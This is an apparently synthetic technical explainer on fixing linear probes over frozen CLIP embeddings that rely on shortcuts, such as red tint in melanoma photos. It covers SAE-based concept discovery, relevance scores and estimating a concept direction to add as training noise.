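# Training linear probes to ignore a shortcut by adding noise along a concept direction

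## Linear probes on frozen embeddings and the shortcuts they learn

Direction noise corrects a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong cue. It leaves the large neural network unchanged and retrains only the small classifier on top, after adding a particular kind of random noise to the training data. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used it on a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, that had learned to treat a red tint in the photograph as evidence against cancer. The method depends on how image models represent what is in a picture.

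### Embeddings and linear probes

A trained image model turns each picture into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or more numbers, and pictures with similar content get nearby embeddings. CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned pictures so that a picture's embedding is close to its caption's. CLIP can therefore classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The text encoder embeds a phrase for each class, such as "photo of a waterbird", and each picture is assigned to the class whose phrase has the nearest embedding.

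A linear probe is another way to classify the same vector. It computes w · x + c, where x is the embedding, w a weight vector and c a bias, and outputs yes when the result is above zero. Training fits w and c to labelled examples, usually by logistic regression, while the image model's weights stay fixed, or "frozen".

Linear probing is attractive mainly because it trains only one layer and so takes little compute, but it can be less accurate than other methods. In the experiments of *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), it required the least compute of the strategies tested and performed worst, with a validation AUC of 59.5% (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of the classes). Practitioners often have little choice, though. Zhang and Ré (2022) point out in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* that many can only get embeddings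 or outputs from a large model through a company's interface, and even those who have the weights may find retraining too expensive.

A probe can also detect features that text-based classification misses. *Big, Bright, or Invisible* (2026), a benchmark of models for CT scans, found a gap between linear probing and text-based retrieval, which suggests that the embeddings contain visual signals that the text encoder cannot access. Neither method could reliably detect some findings. For example, probes did barely better than chance on ground-glass nodules, a faint kind of lung lesion. Researchers also use probes to test what information a network's internal vectors contain, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) traces this use through a decade of work on language models.

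### Shortcuts, core features and worst-group accuracy

If most photographs of cows in a training set show them on grass, a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data and in test data of the same kind but fail when conditions change. The cow's shape is a core feature, meaning one that predicts the label for the right reason and still does so on the beach.

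Ordinary testing does not catch this. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test images, so the cows in the test set stand on grass too, and a grass detector gets the same score as a cow detector. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that the validation images developers use to choose between models normally share the shortcut as well. They also note that several research communities work on this problem under different names. The most common are "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans effect", which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by picking up unrelated signals.

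Worst-group accuracy reveals this reliance on the shortcut. It is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, when the test images are grouped by label and shortcut together. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for the benchmark's 4,795 training images: 3,486 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,069 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these right, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

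The measure has practical drawbacks. Someone has to know the shortcut and label it in every test image. Accuracy is also noisy for small groups. The Waterbirds validation set has 13 waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by almost 8 percentage points. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) explains that each additional shortcut multiplies the number of groups. Two classes and two yes-or-no shortcuts make eight groups.

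### Why a probe can depend on a shortcut more than the model beneath it

A linear probe on CLIP and CLIP's own text-based classification are both linear classifiers on the same image embedding. CLIP scores an image by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and a phrase's embedding, so once the vectors are scaled to length one, the phrase's embedding is the weight vector. Those weights come from training on a large, varied collection of captions, before anyone chooses a dataset to classify. The probe instead learns its weights from the chosen dataset, so if 95% of the waterbirds in it are on water, training will give weight to water because it is a good predictor.

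Frozen embeddings contain many features that a probe can use as shortcuts. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that linear classifiers trained on blood-cell image embeddings from 11 frozen models could identify the scanner that took the image at least as well as the type of cell. A cell-type probe that has learned to use scanner features will lose accuracy in a hospital with different equipment.

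Training adds a pull of its own. Holstege and colleagues analysed logistic regression with a small penalty on the length of w, a common recipe, and showed that it favours directions along which the embeddings vary a lot. Take the principal directions of the embeddings, the perpendicular axes along which they vary independently. Let λₖ be the variance along the k-th of these, and uₖ the weight that the probe gives it once every axis has the same spread. The penalty is then

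‖w‖² = Σₖ uₖ² / λₖ

so weight on a high-variance direction is cheap. In their simulated data the core feature tracked the label closely in every example, while the shortcut matched it in only 90% of the training examples. But the shortcut had five times the scale, which made the same contribution to the score 25 times cheaper. The fitted probe depended heavily on the shortcut, and when the data had enough irrelevant dimensions, it fitted the remaining tenth of the examples by means of noise. Nothing guarantees that a real shortcut lies along a high-variance direction, however. On a language benchmark where the shortcut is a negation word, removing this pull made no significant difference.

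*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests probes that classify handwritten digits overlaid with textures. When texture matched the digit perfectly in training, the probes scored 98.7% on new digits with matching texture and 0.5% on digits with conflicting texture, averaged over ten fixed representations that included CLIP. This is an extreme case, since nothing in those training images favoured shape over texture.

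Zhang and Ré made the direct comparison on four benchmarks, using embeddings from a CLIP ResNet-50 model. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Benchmark | What separates the groups | Text-based | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 36.6 (92.2) | 7.9 (93.5) |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | gender | 74.0 (81.9) | 11.9 (94.7) |
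| Living-17 (animals) | finer species | 6.0 (86.7) | 53.3 (90.8) |
| CIFAR-10.02 (everyday objects) | source of the image | 39.1 (69.9) | 51.3 (77.7) |

The probe raised average accuracy on every benchmark, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on the two with a true shortcut, by 62 points on CelebA. Where the groups were only subtypes or sources within a class, the probe helped the worst group too. Text-based classification was not robust either, and got barely more than a third of the worst group in Waterbirds right.

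### The comparison on CLIP's own failure cases

Dreyer and colleagues ran a broader test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They looked for distractors, which are pictures that CLIP scores highly for a class they don't belong to. Using one mid-sized CLIP model and a fifth of the ImageNet training images, they picked out distractors, flagged the internal features that contributed unusually much to their scores, and inspected those features by hand. They found 76 cases of words with two meanings ("crane" the bird and "crane" the machine), 78 of compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 of writing inside the picture, and 57 of spurious correlation. They added 50 artifacts that other researchers had already catalogued in ImageNet to the spurious correlations.

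For each case, they used AUC to measure how well a classifier's score separates true members of the class from the distractors. They also measured AUC for true members against images of other classes in general, to check that the classifier worked at all. They compared short class names, fuller text prompts and linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings, across CLIP models from the small ViT-B/32 to the much larger ViT-H/14.

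Text-based classification held up better against spurious correlations than the linear classifiers did. It did significantly worse on ambiguous words and on writing in images, as expected, because a linear classifier learns from pictures of the right kind of crane and doesn't use the word. Larger models did better on both measures. Dreyer and colleagues plot these scores instead of tabulating them, so the direction of the gap is clearer than its size. They do report figures for longer class descriptions, which raised the AUC by 0.135 (standard error 0.028) for words with two meanings and by 0.060 (0.020) for compound nouns. Longer descriptions had almost no effect on the AUC for spurious correlations, which changed by −0.001 (0.011).

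Most of the distractors were chosen because text-based classification failed on them, so the test exaggerates that method's weakness on ambiguous words. This selection also put it at a disadvantage in the 57 spurious cases, where it still did better than the linear classifiers. The 50 catalogued artifacts instead put the linear classifiers at a disadvantage, because the artifacts are quirks of ImageNet, which those classifiers were trained on. Earlier work does point in the same direction. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that training a linear layer on ImageNet on top of a fixed CLIP image encoder significantly lowered "effective robustness", which is accuracy on images without the usual shortcut relative to what accuracy on images with the shortcut would predict.

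If the damage arises in the probe, retraining the probe may undo it. One established approach retrains it on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common, on the argument that the underlying network has learned the core features well enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that this can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to shortcuts. This approach also requires knowing which group each image belongs to, whereas direction noise gets its information about the shortcut from the embeddings.

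### Concepts as directions

This approach relies on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in embedding space. If v is the direction for redness, then making a picture redder by an amount t moves its embedding from x to roughly x + tv. The probe's score then changes by t(w · v), where w is the probe's weight vector. So w · v measures how sensitive the probe is to redness, and when it is zero, redness does not affect the score.

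*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe's success does not prove that a model encodes a concept as a direction, though researchers often treat it as proof. In the paper's simulation, a linear readout recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from a random, untrained network once it had about 100 units. Yet those variables accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the network's output, and the rest was curvature that the readout did not capture. Six pretrained vision models were more orderly than a random network but fell well short of one in which the tested concepts are the main straight axes. A single direction for redness is therefore an approximation that may fit the images used to estimate it well and other images less well.

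Someone also has to find the concept, and nobody hands over a list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set:

x = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + b + ε

Each vⱼ is a fixed vector for one latent component. The activation aⱼ measures how strongly that component is present in the picture, b is a constant vector, and ε is the error, the part the sum does not reproduce. Dreyer and colleagues gave their SAEs 30,000 components and allowed at most 64 to be active per picture. They applied the SAEs to the vector just before CLIP's last normalisation and projection.

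With so few allowed, each component should stand for something a person can recognise. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that SAE units correspond much more closely to single concepts than the model's own neurons do. But in one of the larger CLIP models, Dreyer and colleagues kept the 17,455 components that were active on at least 20 images, and for most of these, even the most strongly activating images had little visibly in common. Components with high activations were easier to interpret, and those are the ones likely to influence a prediction.

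### The procedure in five steps

1. Find the shortcut. Train a probe in the ordinary way, split the embeddings into latent components with an SAE, and look for a component that contributes a lot to the predictions but has no business doing so.
2. Estimate its direction. Gather images on which the component is strongly active and images on which it is weakly active, and subtract the average embedding of the weak set from that of the strong set. The result is v.
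3. Add noise. Shift every training embedding by a random multiple of v and leave its label as it was.
4. Retrain the probe on the shifted embeddings, in which the position along v now says less about the label.
5. Test the new probe against the old one, by changing the shortcut in the pictures themselves (adding red, for example) and measuring how far each probe's accuracy moves.

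## Finding the concept that the probe relies on

A linear probe has one weight per embedding dimension, and a single dimension rarely stands for anything a person could name. The search for a shortcut therefore starts with the components of an SAE. Dreyer and colleagues limited each image to 64 active components out of 30,000, fixed each component's vector at length one, and trained the SAE to minimise the squared error of its reconstructions. Training took 3 to 16 hours on data-centre GPUs, depending on the CLIP model. An SAE needs no labels, so it can learn from more images than the probe does. For skin photographs, they trained the SAE on three releases of ISIC, a public archive, although the probe used only one.

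### Relevance as activation times gradient

The next task is to work out how much each component contributes to a prediction. If y is the classifier's score for an image and aⱼ is the activation of component j, the component's relevance is the amount by which the score would fall if aⱼ were zero:

Rⱼ = y − y(aⱼ = 0) ≈ aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

The approximation on the right saves a lot of work, because one gradient calculation covers every component. For a linear probe it is also exact. Substituting the SAE's sum for x gives

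w · x + c = Σⱼ aⱼ(w · vⱼ) + w · b + w · ε + c

so the gradient is w · vⱼ and the relevance is Rⱼ = aⱼ(w · vⱼ). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses the same expansion to find which SAE features a probe reads. The term w · ε is the part of the score that the SAE fails to capture, and if it is large, the shortcut may lie outside the components altogether. The product becomes an approximation again if the SAE works on the vector before CLIP's final normalisation and the probe on the vector after it.

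Activation alone is misleading because it leaves out the probe's weights. Suppose a component for ruler marks has activation 4 and w · v = 0.01, while one for redness has activation 0.5 and w · v = −0.6. The ruler component is eight times as active but adds only 0.04 to the score, while the redness component subtracts 0.3. Dreyer and colleagues saw signs in their two largest CLIP models that some highly active components contribute nothing to the score or lower it.

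They tested the relevance measure on CLIP's text-based classification, with 5,000 ImageNet images from 100 classes. In the deletion test, they zeroed the ten most relevant components one at a time and averaged the score (cosine similarity in percent) over the steps. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a lower average is better. Activation times gradient got 16.76, compared with more than 25 for a random order. Ranking by activation alone gave 19.2 or 21.5, depending on whether they ranked components per image or per class. Logit Lens, which compares a component's vector with the class phrase without accounting for how active the component is, gave 20.0. Multiplying Logit Lens by activation did about as well as the gradient method, at 16.6 and 17.5.

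The insertion test instead starts with every component at zero and restores the most relevant ones first, so higher is better. A random order scored 9.96 and activation alone 19.55. Integrated gradients, a slower method that averages the gradient over ten steps, scored 23.14. Dreyer and colleagues report that activation times gradient restored the score fastest.

All the methods that average relevance over a set of images did much worse when the images were chosen at random instead of from the class in question. Someone auditing a melanoma probe should therefore average over melanoma and non-melanoma images separately.

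Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found a similar advantage for gradients when predicting the effect of setting a single SAE feature to zero. When this had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign correctly in 91–97% of cases, while linear probes did so in only 17–35%, which is worse than chance. Those probes were separate detectors, whose weights need not match anything the model computes. This problem doesn't arise when the probe is the classifier under study, because its weights are the gradient.

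### Which components to flag

Most relevant components ought to be relevant, so the search needs a rule for picking out the odd ones. Dreyer and colleagues propose two.

One rule flags components that are highly relevant but match no expected label. A second CLIP model embeds the images that activate the component most strongly. The component's match to a label is the similarity between the average of those embeddings and the label's embedding, minus a baseline, which is the average's similarity to an empty prompt. On ImageNet, with high activation used as a stand-in for relevance, the rule flagged components for clip art, game renderings, watermarks and car logos. The second CLIP model may have its own biases, which can cause a poor match.

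In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) add a list of suspected shortcuts to the list of valid concepts, so that each component counts as valid, spurious or unexpected. They checked 26 ImageNet classes in a standard image classifier and found relevant spurious or background concepts in every one, such as snow for "shovel". Because these concepts are so common, one has to use the size of their relevance to decide which ones deserve attention.

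The other rule looks for components that matter more than usual. It takes the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of a component's relevance over reference images, usually the training images of one class, and computes

z = (Rⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

for a new image. A value above 3 raises a flag. This is how Dreyer and colleagues found the CLIP failure cases described earlier, with about 200 reference images per class.

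The z-score can miss a shortcut that a probe relies on if the shortcut is common throughout a class. If 95% of the waterbirds in the reference set are on water, high relevance for water is normal, so the z-score won't flag it. The label rule is better suited to this kind of shortcut, and the z-score to one that causes occasional errors. The z-score also produces false alarms. Even if relevance were normally distributed, at least one of 64 active components would exceed the threshold by chance in about one image in twelve.

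Someone then has to look at the top samples of each flagged component and decide what they have in common. For example, two of the most relevant components in the melanoma probe responded to red or pink tints. But a clear pattern in the top samples is weaker evidence than it seems that a component represents a concept, because among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAE features still predicted concepts well when core parts of the SAE were left random instead of being trained.

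### Encoded and used

A concept is encoded if some classifier can read it from the embedding, and the probe uses the concept if changing it changes the probe's output. A frozen model can easily encode a concept that the probe doesn't use, because the embedding stays the same whichever probe is applied to it. For example, a detector that reads redness from the embedding with 99% accuracy shows that redness is encoded, but not whether the melanoma probe gives it any weight.

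*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier evidence for this gap in neural networks generally. Probes have recovered concepts that were irrelevant to a model's task, and deleting a property from a model's internal vectors has often left its predictions unchanged.

For a linear probe, how well w · v measures the use of a concept depends on how accurately v is estimated. Concepts that occur together get similar estimated directions. Rane and colleagues cite a case from CelebA, where beards and neckties both appear almost only in pictures of men. The two estimated directions were nearly the same, and steering an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair. A probe that used beards would therefore seem to use neckties too.

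To test whether the probe relies on a suspected concept, we can change only that concept in a photograph, run both versions through the frozen model and the probe, and compare the scores. The edit can be a tint, a pasted-in ruler, or a mask. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) groups the patches of an image into coherent regions, masks them, and measures how CLIP's prediction changes.

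Dreyer, Berend and colleagues studied a classifier that appeared to use palm trees, carts and Indian people as evidence for "ox". They tested this by generating images that contained these suspected shortcuts but no ox. With one shortcut in the image, the classifier's "ox" score was still easy to distinguish from its score on real oxen (AUC above 0.98). With all three, the AUC fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among the top five predictions for more than half of the images, so testing the shortcuts one at a time would have missed most of the effect.

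Editing images can also show that the flagged components are only part of the shortcut. In a separate melanoma network, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer because they encoded artifacts such as red skin. Even after that, adding red to the test images cut accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%.

Edits rarely change just one thing. For example, a red tint over the whole photograph reddens the lesion as well as the skin around it, and redness in the lesion can be a sign of melanoma. A change in the score shows that the probe responds to something in the edit, but identifying what may require a more careful edit.

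### Finding a shortcut from the classifier's mistakes

The SAE route depends on a person or a list of labels to identify the suspicious components. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's errors instead. The method needs a frozen classifier and a held-out set of images with ordinary class labels, but no labels for the shortcut.

They first cut patches from the images that the classifier assigns to a class, and factorise the network's activations on those patches into about ten concept vectors. The factorisation allows only positive amounts of each concept, so a concept is either present or absent. For every misclassified image they then take one gradient step on the activations a, leaving the network's weights alone:

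a′ = a − d · ∇L

where L is the classification loss and d the step size. The step shows what the classifier would need to see in order to correct its answer.

When the classifier mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the step should add the missing water. When it mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the step should remove the water. The bias score of a concept is the average of two net rates. The first is how often the step switches the concept on in missed members of the class, minus how often it switches it off. The second is how often the step switches the concept off in images wrongly assigned to the class, minus how often it switches it on. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as a shortcut.

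This worked well on Waterbirds. The patches that most activated the concepts above the threshold averaged more than 80% background pixels. Suppressing these concepts at inference raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. This is good evidence that the classifier used the concepts above the threshold.

The results on CelebA were less clear. The flagged concepts' correlation with gender, the known shortcut, averaged only 0.16, against 0.12 for other concepts. Many flagged concepts were about hair, but it was unclear from the pictures whether they represented hair colour, which is the correct cue, or hair length. Suppressing the flagged concepts still raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random suppression gave 45.4%, but with a spread of almost 18 points. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over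 the whole face, so a method based on small patches can detect only parts of it.

The method correctly identified the colour concepts in coloured digits, but suppressing them did not help. In one setting, suppressing them cut worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 15.0%, probably because the colour directions also carried information about the digit's shape.

The method also needs enough mistakes to learn from, and a probe that scores 98% on held-out data with the same shortcut makes few. For a linear probe, the gradient step always runs along w, forwards or backwards, so the method uses much the same information as relevance does. It adds a focus on errors, where the shortcut and the label disagree. The method cannot run unchanged on CLIP embeddings because they contain negative numbers. SAE activations would be a natural replacement, but Vitry and colleagues tested only ordinary image classifiers.

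### Separating correlated concepts with ICON

ICON decomposition, by contrast, starts with a list of candidate concepts, labelled on a few hundred images, and is used to find which of them matter. Rane and colleagues argue that scoring concepts one at a time produces false alarms, because each concept's score also reflects the effects of whatever it correlates with. ICON therefore scores the concepts together and includes the outcome label as another candidate.

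It first looks for the weighted mix of concepts that varies most closely with some direction in the network's internal vectors. It subtracts that pattern from both sides and repeats. Within each mix, the concept with the largest weight gets all the variance it can explain, the next gets what remains, and so on. Adding up over the mixes gives each concept a share of the total variance:

Σₖ Imp(cₖ) + unexplained share = 1

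In simulated images with known answers, these shares had an error of 0.22 in the last hidden layer, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. When irrelevant concepts became more correlated with relevant ones, their measured importance rose 8- to 12-fold with linear probes but barely changed with ICON.

Rane and colleagues then pasted a microscope-lens artifact into 0 to 90% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset and trained a network on each version. The share of the final output that ICON attributed to the artifact rose from about 0 to 43%. They also tested the network that had never seen the artifact, using images in which the artifact was correlated with melanoma. ICON attributed less than 1% to the artifact, while a linear probe's score for it reached 12%.

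In a more realistic case, a network predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while a linear probe also pointed to body mass index and other health variables. When the network was retrained on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

ICON cannot identify a concept that is missing from the list. A large unexplained share suggests that a concept is missing, or that the network encodes a listed concept nonlinearly, which a linear method misses. In the skin-cancer networks, this share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. ICON can also miss a real shortcut that nearly coincides with the label in the audit images, because the rule for shared variance may attribute the shortcut's share to the label. It is therefore safer to use images where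 the two are only weakly related.

To find which concepts a probe on a frozen model relies on, an auditor would apply ICON to the probe's score, because the embedding shows only which concepts are encoded. But ICON loses its advantage when the score is a single number. In the simulations, an ordinary regression on all the concepts, which measures how much worse the fit gets without each one, had a slightly lower error (0.14 against 0.15).

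### When the shortcut is already known

Much of this search is unnecessary if the shortcut is known and labelled, as the background is in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy then shows whether the probe fails on images where the shortcut points to the wrong class, and editing the input can confirm that the shortcut is the cause. The shortcut labels also separate images with the shortcut from those without it, which is all we need to estimate a direction.

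An SAE can still help locate the shortcut more narrowly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a standard test that takes a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are male, and sets to zero the SAE features most associated with the known attribute (here, gender). The drop in bias measures how well those features isolate the attribute.

If the shortcut is known but unlabelled, a text search can find the component that represents it. SemanticLens embeds a phrase such as "red skin" and returns the components whose top-activating images match it best. The activation of the best match can then replace the missing labels.

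## Estimating the direction from strongly and weakly activating samples

Once an SAE component stands in for the shortcut, its activation sorts images by how much of the shortcut they contain. For component j, the steps for estimating the concept direction v are:

1. Run the images through the frozen model and the SAE. For each image, keep the activation aⱼ and the embedding x that the probe receives.
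2. Rank the images by aⱼ.
3. Take n₊ images from the top of the ranking as the strong group and n₋ from the bottom as the weak group.
4. Average the embeddings in each group and subtract:

v = x̄₊ − x̄₋

If hair, lesion size and camera vary independently of redness, they are distributed about equally in both groups, and their effects on the embedding cancel in the subtraction, leaving the shift that goes with redness. The length of v is the distance between the two averages, so more extreme groups give a longer vector.

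### Pattern and filter directions

This subtraction is a special case of regression. Let t be 1 for images in the strong group and 0 for images in the weak group, and suppose that the embedding is a constant plus tv plus noise. Least squares, applied to each coordinate of the embedding separately, then gives

v = Cov(x, t) / Var(t)

which is the pattern direction. If p is the share of images with t = 1, then

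Cov(x, t) = p x̄₊ − p[p x̄₊ + (1 − p) x̄₋] = p(1 − p)(x̄₊ − x̄₋)

and Var(t) = p(1 − p), so the ratio is the difference of the group means. The formula also works with the activation itself in place of t. It then uses every image, including those in the middle of the ranking, and gives the shift per unit of activation. Both versions point the same way if the embedding moves in a straight line as the activation rises.

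Many studies instead train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and use its weight vector, the filter direction. In the simplest case, the embeddings in both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, and the best filter is

f = Σ⁻¹(x̄₊ − x̄₋)

The factor Σ⁻¹ makes f a better detector but turns it away from the concept direction. Suppose that the embedding has two coordinates, each with variance 1 within a group and a correlation of 0.8 between them, and that the concept shifts only the first coordinate, by 1. The pattern direction is (1, 0), which is correct, while the filter direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), which is 39° off. The second coordinate shares most of the first one's noise, so subtracting 0.8 times its value cancels much of that noise and leaves the gap between the groups at 1. The standard deviation of the score falls from 1 to 0.6,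 which reduces the error rate from 31% to 20% when the groups are of equal size.

The filter is therefore useful for detecting the concept, but it is a poor description of how the concept changes an embedding. The true shift changes the score of a probe with weights (0.8, 1) by 0.8. A shift along the filter direction changes the score by 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so someone who mistook the filter for the concept direction would conclude that the probe ignores the concept. Direction noise imitates natural variation in the concept, so it must be added along the pattern direction.

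Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this distinction, which comes from neuroimaging, to the concept vectors of image classifiers. They proved that logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs, another common linear classifier) tend to prefer the weights that leave the least noise in the score. Suppose that each coordinate has independent noise of variance σ², and that extra noise of variance 1 runs at an angle τ to the irrelevant axis. For every unit of weight on the concept axis, the preferred weight on the irrelevant axis is

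−sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

In the example above, τ = 45° and σ² = 1/8. The weight is zero only when the extra noise runs exactly along one of the axes.

Filters also depend on the units of each coordinate. Multiplying one coordinate of every embedding by ten makes the concept's shift along that coordinate, and the pattern direction's entry for it, ten times larger. Logistic regression without a penalty instead divides its weight on that coordinate by ten.

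With few images, the data may not determine a unique filter. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained concept detectors for 148 kinds of object, each on 50 images with the object and 50 without. Logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for every kind. When that happens, infinitely many weight vectors fit equally well, and the choice among them depends on the optimiser. The difference of means is uniquely determined by the data and has no settings to tune.

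### Tests against a known direction

Measuring the error of an estimated direction requires the true one, which Pahde and colleagues obtained by editing images. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in a bone-age dataset. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. For each image with the concept, they made a copy without it. The difference between the model's internal vectors for the two images is the true shift for that image, and they scored an estimated direction by its average cosine similarity to these shifts.

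The pattern direction scored significantly higher than an SVM's filter in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, on all three datasets. The filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as the theory predicts. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and 100 irrelevant signals, the pattern direction stayed accurate at every angle of the added noise, while the SVM's filter did not.

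When Pahde and colleagues mislabelled a growing share of clean images as timestamped, the filters quickly got worse, but the pattern direction stayed close to the true direction. This is because, if a share m of the strong group are really typical members of the weak group, the difference of means shrinks from v to (1 − m)v, which points the same way. An SAE component that sometimes responds to the wrong images can therefore still give a good direction, as long as those images have nothing else in common.

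The cartoon birds were used to test whether a direction reveals what a classifier uses. Only one part defines each class, so the classifier has to rely on that part, and moving along the part's direction should consistently change the class score. With pattern directions, the score changed as expected for every image in VGG16 and in a newer network, EfficientNet-B0. Filter directions missed some of the classifier's reliance on the part. In a third network, ResNet18, both kinds of direction gave perfect results.

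Pahde and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate direction gives a better correction. They fine-tuned each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the estimated direction, then measured its accuracy on test images that all contained the artifact. The table gives this accuracy in percent. "Best filter" is the best of four types of linear classifier.

| Network | Brightness: uncorrected | Best filter | Pattern | Timestamp: uncorrected | Best filter | Pattern |
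|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 28 | 37 | 69 |
| ResNet50 | 48 | 55 | 59 | 51 | 69 | 71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46 | 75 | 75 | 55 | 67 | 72 |
| Vision transformer | 38 | 62 | 61 | 67 | 72 | 73 |

The large gain is in VGG16 with timestamps, where accuracy on clean images fell only from 82% to 80%. The vision transformer matters most here, because the CLIP image encoders that Dreyer and colleagues studied are vision transformers. On that model, the pattern direction only tied with the best filter, logistic regression. But the other three filters did worse, with 39–48% on brightness and 61–67% on timestamps, and someone who uses the pattern direction doesn't have to know in advance which filter will work.

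The advantage also shrank for a naturally occurring artifact, band-aids in the skin photographs. The pattern direction raised VGG16's accuracy from 75% to 79%, and the best filter raised it to 78%. The other networks depended so little on band-aids that the choice of direction barely affected their accuracy.

### Why not use the SAE's own vector

Estimating a new vector for the component is useful even though the SAE already has one, vⱼ. In the CLIP study by Dreyer and colleagues, vⱼ lies before CLIP's last normalisation and projection, and the probe's embedding lies after them. The normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their overall size and rescales each entry. The projection then multiplies the result by a matrix. In the ViT-L/14 model, this reduces the vector from 1,024 entries to 768, so vⱼ can't be added to an embedding.

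Passing vⱼ through the same normalisation and projection gives a vector vⱼ′ with the right number of entries. But the normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, so the effect of the component depends on what else is in the image. Dreyer and colleagues derived the change in the embedding per unit of activation, leaving out a small constant that the normalisation adds:

∂x/∂aⱼ = (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖x̃‖) · [vⱼ′ − cos(ṽⱼ, x̃) · x]

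Here x̃ and ṽⱼ are the image's vector and the component's vector before normalisation, each with the mean of its entries subtracted. The factor in front makes the shift smaller for images with a large x̃. The last term subtracts a multiple of the image's own embedding, so the direction differs from image to image. A single v has to be an average of these directions, and the difference of means gives such an average directly from real embeddings.

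An SAE trained on the final embeddings would put vⱼ in the right space, but the two vectors would still differ. Substituting the SAE's sum into the difference of means gives

x̄₊ − x̄₋ = Σₖ (āₖ₊ − āₖ₋) vₖ + (ε̄₊ − ε̄₋)

where āₖ₊ and āₖ₋ are the average activations of component k in the strong and weak groups. The difference therefore includes every component that is more active in the strong group, as well as anything the SAE failed to reproduce. This helps when the SAE has split one concept across several components, as it may have done with the red and pink tints in the melanoma probe. It does harm when the other components merely tend to occur together with the concept.

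In a related comparison, Pahde and colleagues factorised VGG16's internal vectors into concept directions without using labels, and compared each with the true timestamp direction. The best of them was closer to the true direction than the SVM's filter, but not as close as the difference of means. The comparison covered only one artifact in one network, and the factorisation was not an SAE. The comparison also favoured the unlabelled method, since picking the best direction required knowing the true one.

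### Choosing the strong and weak groups

Stricter cut-offs increase the difference between the groups but leave fewer images to average. As a rough guide, if activations follow a normal distribution and the embedding moves in proportion to them, comparing the top 27% of images with the bottom 27% is the most precise choice. It is as precise as a regression on 81% of all the images. The equivalent figure is 64% for splitting the images into halves, 43% for comparing the top and bottom 5%, and 14% for comparing the top and bottom 1%.

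SAE activations are usually far from normally distributed. With at most 64 of 30,000 components active per image, the average component is active on about 0.2% of images, or about 54 images in a collection the size of ISIC 2019 (25,331 images). For such a component, the whole strong group may consist of those 54 images, and almost every other image has an activation of exactly zero.

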